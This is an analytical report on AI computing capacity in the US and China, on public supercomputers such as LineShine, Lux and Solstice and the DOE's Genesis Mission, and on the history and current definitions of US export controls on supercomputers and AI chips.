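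The images cannot show what is inside the buildings, so Epoch AI assumes they contain Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. It also assumes chips fill about 76% of the available space, the reported occupancy for the wider Horinger development zone. If every rack were full, the buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

On the central estimate, Horinger has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. It would have about 10% even with full racks, so the assumption about occupancy makes little difference. But Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power capacity, so it needs about two and a half times as much power for the same amount of computing. The gap is therefore due partly to Horinger's smaller size and partly to its less efficient chips.

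Horinger's capacity quadrupled in 14 months, about as fast as the world record was rising, but Epoch AI expects it to grow more slowly. Building 2 should bring it to 104,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The analysts inferred this from a local government notice that the building was complete, allowing three months to install servers. Building 6 should bring the total to 141,000 in early 2028, when the largest American site could have 3.7 million. An unconfirmed report mentions a second phase with up to 50 buildings in all.

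The 7% figure somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Horinger is not China's largest site. Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei has about 130,000 H100-equivalents, or 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 for the Ulanqab site and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027, which would be about a fifth of the record Epoch AI expects around then.

TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 newer Ascend 950DT chips at another site in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's projection for Building 6 implies that each of these chips equals about half an H100, so the installation would equal roughly 80,000 H100s. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users, not to train models.

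### American and Chinese totals

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. Epoch AI derives these shares from customs records and estimates of domestic production. The ratio of about seven to one is wider than the five to one that Pilz and colleagues found, but the two studies use different methods, so the difference does not prove that China has fallen further behind.

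Smuggling makes China's total particularly hard to estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That would give China about 2 million, or 10% of all the chips sold worldwide, which agrees with the customs-based share. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so if the estimate for chips that weren't smuggled is right, China had between 1.6 and 2.9 million in total.

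China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could account for most of the difference.

In October 2026, a Chinese ministry official announced a figure of 2,592 exaflops. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it would equal about 2.6 million H100s, which is plausible given Epoch AI's estimate for ten months earlier. At 8-bit precision, it would equal only 1.3 million.

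Chinese chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips. These figures do not show how much of the shortfall export controls caused. The totals also count chips by where they are installed, although Chinese companies can use some chips abroad remotely.

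### Why the TOP500 had so few new systems

The TOP500 had a record low of 27 new systems in November 2026. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that the list's organisers believe this is because growth has moved to "AI factories", and from machines built for the hardest single problems to machines that handle many jobs at once. This could mean that AI companies buy most of the new hardware, or that they leave too little for everyone else, though the evidence for the first claim is much better.

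The combined HPL speed of all 500 systems rose by only 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, but most of that growth does not appear on the list because the owners of the new systems do not submit results. The 200,000 Nvidia chips in the original Colossus have a combined FP64 peak of about 13 exaflop/s. If they ran HPL as efficiently as Frontier, they would score almost 9 exaflop/s, four times LineShine's result, and even at half that efficiency Colossus would lead the ranking.

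Turnover was already low before the AI boom. TOP500 (2020) reported that in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared, its list had the fewest new entries since 1993. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the slowdown to 2008 and links the list's slower growth to the end of Dennard scaling. Until then, smaller transistors had used proportionally less power, so chips could become much faster without using more electricity. Once that stopped, owners had less reason to replace a machine after a few years.

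The timing since 2023 also doesn't fit the AI explanation well. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) counted nine new systems among the top 25 and 8% of the other 475, or about 47 in all. Two years later, The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) counted 45 new systems. The number hardly changed while AI companies were buying chips at an extraordinary rate, then fell to 27 within a year.

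Some of the decline may reflect owners' waning interest in the list. ServeTheHome said submitters' interest had been waning for years, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*, reports that running HPL has become a distraction as more computing power becomes privately owned. Nvidia's newest chips also have weak FP64 hardware, which makes running HPL even less attractive. Some public institutions, including the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, also don't submit their systems.

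Public buyers can still get accelerators. The highest new entry on the TOP500 list, at number 12, is Hangang, a South Korean public system with Nvidia chips that scores 0.343 exaflop/s. Lux, a US Department of Energy machine with recent AMD accelerators, enters at number 14 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Both are large projects, and smaller centres may find it harder to compete for chips. A count of new entries cannot show whether AI companies are crowding them out. That would require evidence of cancelled orders, longer delivery times or prices beyond their budgets.

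## Why do governments keep building exascale machines?

Governments justify exascale machines by citing secret security work, scientific results, support for domestic chipmakers, independence from foreign suppliers and, increasingly, AI. National prestige is also a motive. The case for public machines is strongest for FP64 simulations that keep a large computer in use all year. It is much weaker for frontier AI, because public machines are too small to compete with company data centres.

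### Secret work does not require ownership

Weapons codes and intercepted messages cannot go to an ordinary public cloud. They need isolated networks, guarded buildings and staff with security clearances, but the government does not have to own the hardware. Under the National Security Agency's $2 billion contract with HPE, the company supplies and manages the machines and the agency pays to use them. Amazon and Microsoft also run isolated clouds for classified US data.

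Scale is the better argument for government ownership. A large weapons simulation needs tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network. A company that built such a machine inside a secure site could not easily rent it to anyone else, so the government would pay for the whole machine anyway.

### Scientific results

From 2016 to 2024, the US Department of Energy spent about $1.8 billion on the Exascale Computing Project, which prepared software for exascale machines and paid for some chip research. The machines themselves, Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan, cost roughly another $1.7 billion. The project's researchers adapted about two dozen scientific applications to run on accelerators. They aimed to make a selected group of these applications at least 50 times as fast as in 2016, and one application, the plasma simulation WarpX, became about 500 times as fast.

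Faster programs are only indirect evidence of better science. A direct test would compare discoveries made on the machines with what researchers could have achieved by spending the same $3.5 billion on smaller computers, laboratory equipment or salaries. Computing centres mostly count users, papers and prizes, but strong teams would probably have published good work anyway. Comparing the later work of teams that narrowly won time on a machine with that of teams that narrowly missed it would be more informative. For now, the best evidence comes from work that smaller machines could not do at a useful speed, such as global climate simulations with kilometre-sized cells.

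Recent US budget requests fit the scientific argument poorly. *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the fiscal 2027 request would cut DOE's Office of Science by 13% and its Earth and environmental modelling by 76%. The modelling budget has supported E3SM's prize-winning SCREAM model. The request also sought $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, partly to support three AI supercomputers. Congress may not agree to the cuts. AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026) reports that a House committee backed a 1% increase for the Office of Science.

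### Chipmakers and prestige

Supercomputer contracts give chipmakers a large early customer willing to try new designs. In 2012, Oak Ridge's Titan became the first supercomputer to use GPUs at scale, according to OLCF, the laboratory's computing facility. AMD has probably gained the most from later contracts. It supplied the accelerators for Frontier and El Capitan, and it sells AI companies a chip closely related to El Capitan's. Roach puts AMD's share of the November 2026 TOP500 at more than 40%.

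Intel's experience was much worse. Aurora arrived years late, and Intel soon discontinued the GPU line it had developed for the machine. The contracts therefore look like a useful but risky form of industrial support. Nobody can say how much of AMD's success they caused, because AMD might have entered the AI market without them.

Prestige is harder to test as a motive because governments rarely admit to it, although laboratories advertise their rankings. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) notes that each of its last four flagship machines was once the world's fastest. But if rankings were the main aim, owners would submit every fast machine and design new ones to do well on HPL, the FP64 benchmark used for the rankings. China has not submitted the Sugon 8000, and the newest American machines are designed more for AI than for FP64.

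### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme that aims to use AI to double US scientific productivity within ten years. According to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, the administration compares the programme to the Manhattan Project and presents it as a way to restore American technological leadership against China.

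Science has no agreed measure of productivity. AI could easily double the number of papers without doubling what they add to knowledge. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from IFP, a think tank that supports the programme, criticises the programme's 26 separate challenges and asks for outcomes that DOE can measure. A few challenges already have them, including one that aims to build nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half.

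The programme centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as a system connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. A team looking for a new material, for example, could train a model on old measurements, use it to propose candidates, and simulate the best ones on a supercomputer. An automated laboratory could then make and test a few of them, and the results would improve the model.

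Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, says that preparing existing datasets for AI still takes a huge effort. Computing power will not help much in fields where the data are poor or experiments take months.

In December 2025, DOE announced its first large awards, worth $320 million, to begin building the platform (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025). Most of the awards went to national laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025).

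The first 278 research projects followed in July 2026. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest, on nuclear energy, will receive $60 million over three years. The American Institute of Physics puts this at about a fifth of the total. That leaves an average of less than $1 million for each of the others, so most are small trials of new methods.

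Larger awards came in October. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 projects that share $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, and puts the first-year total at 297 projects. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a digital copy of its experimental fusion device to help plan its operation. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, will use AI to design chips that can withstand radiation and extreme cold.

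None of these projects has run long enough to show whether scientific productivity is rising. DOE could learn a lot by comparing the funded teams with those it narrowly rejected. It should have plenty of teams to compare, because the call for proposals drew the largest response in the department's history.

### How much of the money is new?

About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The Department of Defense alone expects to provide over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget. NASA estimates its contribution at more than $100 million over several years. These commitments are weaker than new appropriations because agencies can count work they already planned, and future budgets depend on Congress.

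Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to AI models and other support. The value of these gifts is hard to judge, because a company can count computing time at its retail price even if providing it costs much less. Microsoft's share is $60 million. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that $40 million of that is cloud and AI credits for researchers over three years. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the credits would pay for about 760 of them running continuously for the three years.

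Congress has been cautious about new money. Both chambers rejected the administration's request to move $1.2 billion in unspent hydrogen funds to the Office of AI and Quantum. A draft Senate bill would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. Gil told Wilkinson that a shortage of money is keeping the mission from having the impact it should.

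Many physicists expect to lose money to the programme. Almeida (2026), writing for a company that sells grant-writing software, reports that DOE cut nuclear physics programme budgets by about a third for 2026 and redirected the money internally, although Congress had kept the Office of Science's funding fairly steady. A vendor's blog is not strong enough evidence for the size of that cut. DOE also decided to merge its nuclear and particle physics offices. According to *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science* (McKenzie, 2026), it was unclear who would manage the combined budget.

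In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. He has also argued, in the interview *Darío Gil* (Nuwer, 2026), that AI and quantum computers are the new scientific instruments of the age, comparable to telescopes and microscopes. On that view, money for Genesis is money for science in general, but that argument doesn't help a physicist who needs a detector or a graduate student instead of an AI model.

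IFP finds that most of the early funding came from DOE's regular budget, with smaller amounts from a 2025 tax and spending law. Because the regular budget is fixed, DOE almost certainly moved some money from other work, though it is unclear how much research lost funding. IFP also notes that the challenges draw largely on existing laboratory projects, which might have received money anyway.

A commenter under *NSF National Science Board and politics* (2026), a post on a physics blog, argues that Genesis relabels spending the government had already planned and also takes money from academic research for AI companies. These complaints partly conflict, because the more Genesis relabels planned spending, the less it redirects. Companies lead only 7% of the July projects, but they make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions, so counting only project leaders understates their role.

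The wider budget matters more than either complaint. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's science adviser told Congress total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Trump’s $293 million bet to supercharge science faces spending headwinds* that Genesis should be part of a larger research programme and cannot replace the other agencies' work. Even a very good AI platform could fail to double scientific output if fewer scientists have money to use it.

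### Lux, Discovery, Equinox and Solstice

Four new machines are meant to give DOE more AI capacity. Their sizes in the table are estimates based on the number of chips and the assumption that "Blackwell", Nvidia's name for a family of chips, means the B200.

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Terms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 10,000 | AMD and DOE co-invest | running since November 2026 |
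| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | not known | competitive purchase | delivery planned for 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 23,000 | partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | late |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 230,000 | partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | no public delivery date |

Lux shows how much a machine's AI capacity can now differ from its FP64 speed. OLCF lists its peak as 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and 0.317 exaflops in FP64, and its HPL score as 0.221 exaflops. Lux has about a tenth of LineShine's HPL speed but nearly the same capacity for AI training.

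DOE bought Discovery through traditional competitive bidding, but it shares the investment in Lux with AMD. Oak Ridge supplies the site for Lux and runs the machine, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Super duper computer AMD does it again*. MeriTalk reports that the partners also share the computing power. DOE puts the combined public and private investment in Lux and Discovery at more than $1 billion but gives no breakdown.

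The Department of Energy (DOE) expected partnerships to cut the time to build a supercomputer from years to months. In October 2025 it announced Lux, planned for early 2026, but the machine opened in November 2026, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer, powering everything from nuclear fusion* (Amir, 2026). Thirteen months is still quick, and much of the time saved probably comes from using chips that AMD already sold, whereas Discovery needs a processor and an accelerator that were still in development when DOE ordered it.

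The Argonne partnership is much less certain. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gives the first half of 2026 as the delivery date for Equinox. In July 2026, *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing facility (ALCF), still described Solstice and Equinox as in early development. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, Oracle agreed to give DOE immediate access to some of its existing accelerators, so Argonne's scientists did not have to wait for Equinox to begin AI work.

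Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, finds it unclear who will pay for Solstice or where it will be housed. The rejected $1.2 billion request included money to operate Lux, Equinox and Solstice and to upgrade the laboratories for them. Even with private investment, the government faces substantial costs, which Congress has not agreed to cover at the level requested.

Solstice would have more AI capacity than the six public machines in the earlier table of training times combined, but only about a fifth as much as Colossus 2. Its value for simulation depends on which Blackwell chip it uses. Its FP64 peak would be about 4 exaflop/s with B200s, well above El Capitan's, but below 0.15 exaflop/s with B300s.

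### Europe's partial independence

The European Union builds supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint programme with national governments. *TOP500 June 2026* (2026), from the Institute of Physics Belgrade, describes technological sovereignty as one of EuroHPC's main aims. JUPITER, Europe's first exascale machine, costs about €500 million, including six years of operation. It scored 0.793 exaflop/s on the HPL benchmark in June 2025 and reached exactly one exaflop/s that November, according to *Top500 Supercomputers List, November 2025* (2025).

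Nearly all of that speed comes from Nvidia chips. Europe's second exascale machine, Alice Recoque in France, will use AMD processors and accelerators in a system built by the French company Eviden. European companies have tried to develop an alternative, but the first processor from SiPearl, a French chip designer, is years late and cannot replace an AI accelerator.

Owning the machines still gives Europe some independence. European operators decide who uses JUPITER, keep the data on site and can continue to run it if an American cloud company withdraws its services. But they cannot expand it or build a successor without foreign chips.

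Dependence is growing with AI. *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the combined capacity of 35 new Nvidia machines in Europe at up to 800 exaflops. Even if that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals the capacity of about 810,000 H100s, which is less than that of Colossus 2. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, as chipmakers' totals often do, it equals half as many H100s.

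The European Commission also plans up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and announced a €20 billion fund for them in 2025. Five sites using chips like the B200 would together match Colossus 2. They would give European developers far more capacity than JUPITER does, but for the foreseeable future most of the chips will have to come from American companies.

### Britain and Japan

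Britain's Conservative government announced an £800 million exascale machine at the University of Edinburgh in 2023. The Labour government cancelled it in August 2024, saying its predecessor had not set aside the money. By then the university had already spent £31 million on a building for it. In June 2025 the same government revived the project with up to £750 million.

The scientific argument hardly changed in those ten months, but the government's interest in AI and economic growth did. ARCHER2, the Edinburgh machine that the new one would replace, scored about 0.02 exaflop/s on HPL, roughly 1% of LineShine's result. British researchers can apply for time on some foreign machines, but they cannot plan a decade of work around another country's priorities.

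Japan has given up some independence in processor design to get a faster machine. Fugaku, which led the TOP500 from 2020 to 2022, uses only Japanese-designed processors. Its successor, FugakuNEXT, will combine Fujitsu CPUs with Nvidia GPUs and should start operating around 2030. RIKEN, the institute that runs Fugaku, wants applications to run up to 100 times as fast on roughly the same electricity. It expects only a five- to tenfold gain from hardware and the rest from software, lower precision and AI. Comparing whole applications on the two machines would test this target much better than a new record on HPL, the TOP500 benchmark.

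### China's stated aims

Chinese plans call for "independent and controllable" computing technology, and the 2016–2020 five-year plan supported three competing exascale prototypes. LineShine is strong evidence that this policy has worked for simulation, since IPB describes it as built without foreign processors or accelerators. It is much weaker evidence of independence in AI because its low-precision speed is modest.

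China also treats computing power as public infrastructure, like electricity or railways. A 2023 government plan set a target of 300 exaflops by 2025 and called for better links between computing centres, so that companies and local governments could use distant machines. Officials would have to publish how busy the centres are, who uses them and what the work costs to show that this capacity is used well. LineShine's scientific applications show that researchers can use the whole machine, but provide little evidence of its value to industry.

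### Renting from companies

A public machine is usually cheaper than a rented one for steady work. El Capitan cost about $600 million, and its electricity would cost about $90 million over five years at $70 per megawatt-hour. A generous allowance for staff, maintenance and the building might bring the total to $1 billion. Renting 46,000 H100s for five years at $2 an hour each would cost about $4 billion.

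On these assumptions, the rental price would have to fall to 50 cents an hour to match the cost of ownership. A very large customer could negotiate a discount, but probably not one of 75%. Renting would also be cheaper if the laboratory needed the machine less than a quarter of the time. Weapons laboratories and national computing centres usually have more work than they can run, so renting makes sense mainly for occasional projects, such as training one large model.

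Renting also lets users switch to newer chips. A laboratory that buys a machine keeps the same design for five years or more, a serious drawback in AI, where hardware changes quickly. IFP suggests that because industry can spend far more on computing, DOE should consider coordinating and reducing risks for others instead of trying to lead alone. IFP would focus public effort on basic science, classified research and national problems such as the electricity grid.

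Owning a machine gives a government more control over how it is used. NNSA could move El Capitan to classified work when it chose, and Argonne could use Aurora for science instead of more benchmark runs. A government that rents computing time has only the rights in its contract. In partnerships such as Lux, control depends on how the contract divides the machine's time, especially when both partners want it at once.

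The need for FP64 performance may become the strongest practical reason to keep buying public machines. Matching El Capitan's FP64 peak would take about 42,000 H100s but more than two million B300s. As cloud companies replace their older chips, they will probably have less FP64 hardware to rent out. The public owners of Discovery and Alice Recoque are among the customers for AMD's MI430X, which keeps strong FP64 performance. If governments stopped placing such orders, chipmakers would have even less reason to design for simulation.

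## What do US export controls forbid, and what counts as a supercomputer?

US export controls forbid companies from selling China the fastest AI chips, or chips for a supercomputer, without a licence. Companies also need a licence to send almost anything American to the organisations behind China's largest supercomputers. The legal definition of a supercomputer dates from October 2022 and counts only FP64 and FP32 speed, so it suits simulation machines much better than AI data centres. A separate measure applies to individual chips, and the US government has reversed its policy on them several times since April 2025.

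### How a sale comes to need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. It usually requires exporters to apply for a licence rather than banning a sale outright, and it publishes how it will treat each kind of application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it assesses each sale without presuming that it should refuse.

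Some licence requirements depend on both the item and its destination, so exporters look up the product's control code together with the country. The code for advanced AI chips, 3A090, comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first broad set of controls on AI chip exports to China. An American company can ship an H100 to most customers in Germany without a licence, but needs one to ship it to a customer in Beijing.

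Other requirements depend on the buyer. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence for specified US goods. For the Chinese supercomputer builders on the list, this includes everything the regulations cover, even ordinary servers and cables. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To add an organisation, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that it threatens US interests, a much lower standard than proof.

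End-use rules depend on what the buyer plans to do with the product. Under *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a chip needs a licence if the seller knows that it will go into a supercomputer in China. The rule covers chips that perform as few as eight trillion operations per second, less than 1% of an H100's 16-bit speed. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the rule by avoiding questions. BIS can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a licence.

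The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. Without it, a Chinese company could avoid the controls by designing a chip and having it made in Taiwan. Almost every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a Taiwanese factory needs a US licence to supply China with a restricted AI chip, or with a chip that it knows will go into a Chinese supercomputer. Since October 2022, the rule has also covered chips for certain organisations on the Entity List, including China's national supercomputing centres.

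A chip manufacturer still has to find out who its customer is. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies (bare pieces of silicon) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

### From one Cray to 190,000 MTOPS

In the 1980s, so few companies made supercomputers that governments could negotiate individual sales. The United States and Japan, home to the main manufacturers, agreed in 1984 to coordinate their exports, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) describe in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress.

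India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. US officials worried that it could also help design nuclear weapons, or that its technology could reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* describes a year of deadlock over safeguards. India had asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24. In October 1987, it settled for the single-processor XMP-14, priced at $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*.

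An Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of parliament, that the two models used identical processors and exactly the same technology. The United States had limited how much computing power India got, not how advanced it was. The sale also came with physical conditions to control how the computer was used. ThePrint recounts that the building needed high fences and armed guards, and that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room.

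As more companies made fast computers, the US government replaced individual agreements with a general limit on computer speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), sets out how to calculate a machine's MTOPS. An exporter worked out the speed of each processing element, adjusted it for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the results for the whole machine.

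| Year | Limit (MTOPS) | Meaning of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | definition of a supercomputer |
| 1994 | 1,500 | definition of a supercomputer |
| 1996 | 2,000 or 7,000 | licence needed for China, Russia, India and Pakistan; the lower figure for military users |
| 2000 | 6,500 or 12,300 | same, as of February |
| 2001 | 85,000 | licence needed for the same group, any user |
| 2002 | 190,000 | same |

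The highest limit in the table rose about 127-fold between 1994 and 2002, but ordinary computers kept catching up. McLoughlin and Fergusson put a new desktop computer in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the 1994 threshold for a supercomputer. A Cray used to design the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter, had a performance of 958 MTOPS.

A second problem, which raising the limit could not solve, was that buyers could connect many small computers into a large one. Each machine might be legal to export even if the resulting cluster was not. A congressional committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were already building such clusters. In 2001, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that neither MTOPS nor any other single number could adequately measure their performance.

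US officials also struggled to check where the machines went. In 1997, a Sun computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha after a Hong Kong distributor sold it without a licence. China later returned it. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory and agreed to move them only after two years of negotiation. Congress began requiring inspections of delivered computers, but by January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700 inspections.

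In 2006 the government adopted a measure of computer performance that counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) calls double precision, which uses 64-bit numbers, the most meaningful measure of a high-performance computer. The formula gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, because officials considered them more valuable for national security. The formula made sense when the main concern was weapons simulation, but it ignored faster low-precision arithmetic.

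### Naming China's supercomputer builders

By 2015, the main concern had shifted from whole machines to processors, because China was building the world's fastest computer, Tianhe-2, with Intel chips. In 2014, the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to supply more of them, then refused Intel's application. In February 2015, the department added the machine's builder, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), and three national supercomputing centres to the Entity List.

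The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) gives an unusually specific reason for its restrictions, stating that Tianhe-2 and an earlier machine, Tianhe-1A, "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". The government published no evidence for this, so outsiders cannot judge the strength of the claim. It chose to review license applications case by case rather than presume denial. The Benton Institute's *US Agencies Block Technology Exports for Supercomputer in China* describes the restrictions as a blow to Intel and other suppliers.

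The next listings covered organisations that might build an exascale machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) identifies NUDT, the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology as the leaders of China's exascale programme. Sugon had publicly acknowledged having military customers, and the Wuxi institute was owned by a research institute of the Chinese military. The notice added both organisations and three chip companies linked to Sugon to the list, with a presumption that export licence applications would be denied.

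The 2019 notice also shows a weakness of controlling exports by name. After it was first listed, NUDT bought goods under another name, Hunan Guofang Keji University, using four addresses that were not on the list. BIS added the name and the addresses, and changed its license review policy for NUDT to a presumption of denial.

In April 2021, BIS listed seven more organisations: four national supercomputing centres and three chip designers, including Phytium. In the Commerce Department's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, called supercomputers vital for "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons and national security systems". The case against each organisation was much less specific than in 2015. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), BIS accused all seven together of activities that support China's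 military, its modernisation "and/or" weapons of mass destruction.

Under this broader reasoning, the ability to build large computers is itself a threat, because the same machine can run civilian and military programs. BIS had listed the organisations behind both of China's known exascale machines before those machines appeared. Sugon built the Sugon 8000, and LineShine is at the Shenzhen centre that BIS listed in 2021.

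### What the 2022 definition counts

The Entity List works only if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) knows the buyer, so in October 2022 BIS added a rule for any supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or 200 petaflop/s in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That is the volume of 6,400 square feet of racks 6.5 feet high, and it may include empty space between racks and adjacent floors of a building.

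The speed limits are far below exascale. LineShine's processors have twice the peak speed in FP32 that they have in FP64, so the machine reaches both limits at once, with about 830 of its 22,680 nodes. The pair of limits therefore fits a processor designed for simulation very well.

The table shows how many AI chips it takes to reach each limit, based on their rated speeds. The last column uses TF32, an Nvidia format that takes 32-bit numbers but multiplies them with only about the precision of FP16. The definition does not specify whether TF32 counts as 32-bit arithmetic.

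| Chip | 100 petaflop/s in FP64 | 200 petaflop/s in ordinary FP32 | 200 petaflop/s if TF32 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LX2 (LineShine) | 1,660 | 1,660 | not applicable |
| H100 | 1,490 | 2,990 | 400 |
| H20 | 100,000 | 4,550 | 2,700 |
| B200 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 160 |
| B300 | 77,000 | 2,500 | 160 |

The FP64 limit barely restricts data centres built with the newest AI chips. One with 70,000 B300s would stay below it, yet have roughly twice the AI computing power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger site. The FP32 limit still applies to such a data centre, but only because AI chips happen to retain fast 32-bit arithmetic. Chips that worked only in 16 bits or fewer would not count towards either limit, however many a company connected.

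A cluster's legality can depend on whether TF32 performance counts toward the limit. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same FP32 and TF32 speeds as the H100. The cluster's combined peak is about 137 petaflop/s in ordinary FP32, which is below the limit, but about 1,010 petaflop/s in TF32, five times the limit. IFP considers a breach likely, but only if TF32 counts.

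The definition is also becoming outdated, as the MTOPS limits did. Reaching 100 petaflop/s in FP64 took about half of Summit's 27,648 accelerators in 2019, but it now takes 1,490 H100s. These fit into about 47 racks, so many ordinary commercial data centres now contain a supercomputer in the legal sense.

The volume limit excludes computing power spread thinly across a large site, but it rarely exempts a normal data centre. IFP calculates that 2,703 H20s in standard racks, with aisles, take up about 15,300 cubic feet. An operator would have to spread them over more than 2.7 times that volume to fall outside the definition. This would waste space and require longer cables, but the chips could still work together. The calculation is approximate because the definition does not specify whether cooling equipment counts.

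### Total processing performance

BIS rates individual chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's theoretical speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. If a chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. A chip made for data centres needs a licence for export to China if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and slower chips can also need one.

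Multiplying by the bit length prevents a chipmaker from getting under the limit just by changing number formats. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in 16 bits and 1,979 trillion in 8 bits, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. The old MTOPS formula also adjusted for number length, but TPP is much better suited to AI because it accounts for low-precision speed.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains how to calculate TPP for a CPU whose maker does not publish the speed. The exporter first calculates the speed by multiplying the number of cores, the clock rate and the operations each core can perform per cycle. LineShine's LX2 processor performs 60.3 trillion FP64 operations per second, and multiplying 60.3 by 64 bits gives a TPP of about 3,860.

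The result is the same for FP32 and FP16, because the LX2's speed doubles each time the length of the numbers halves. Its floating-point performance alone would put the chip below 4,800. But it can also perform 960 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, which gives a score of 960 × 8 = 7,680. Its classification therefore depends on 8-bit integers, which are of little use for physical simulation and which LineShine's published AI training runs did not use.

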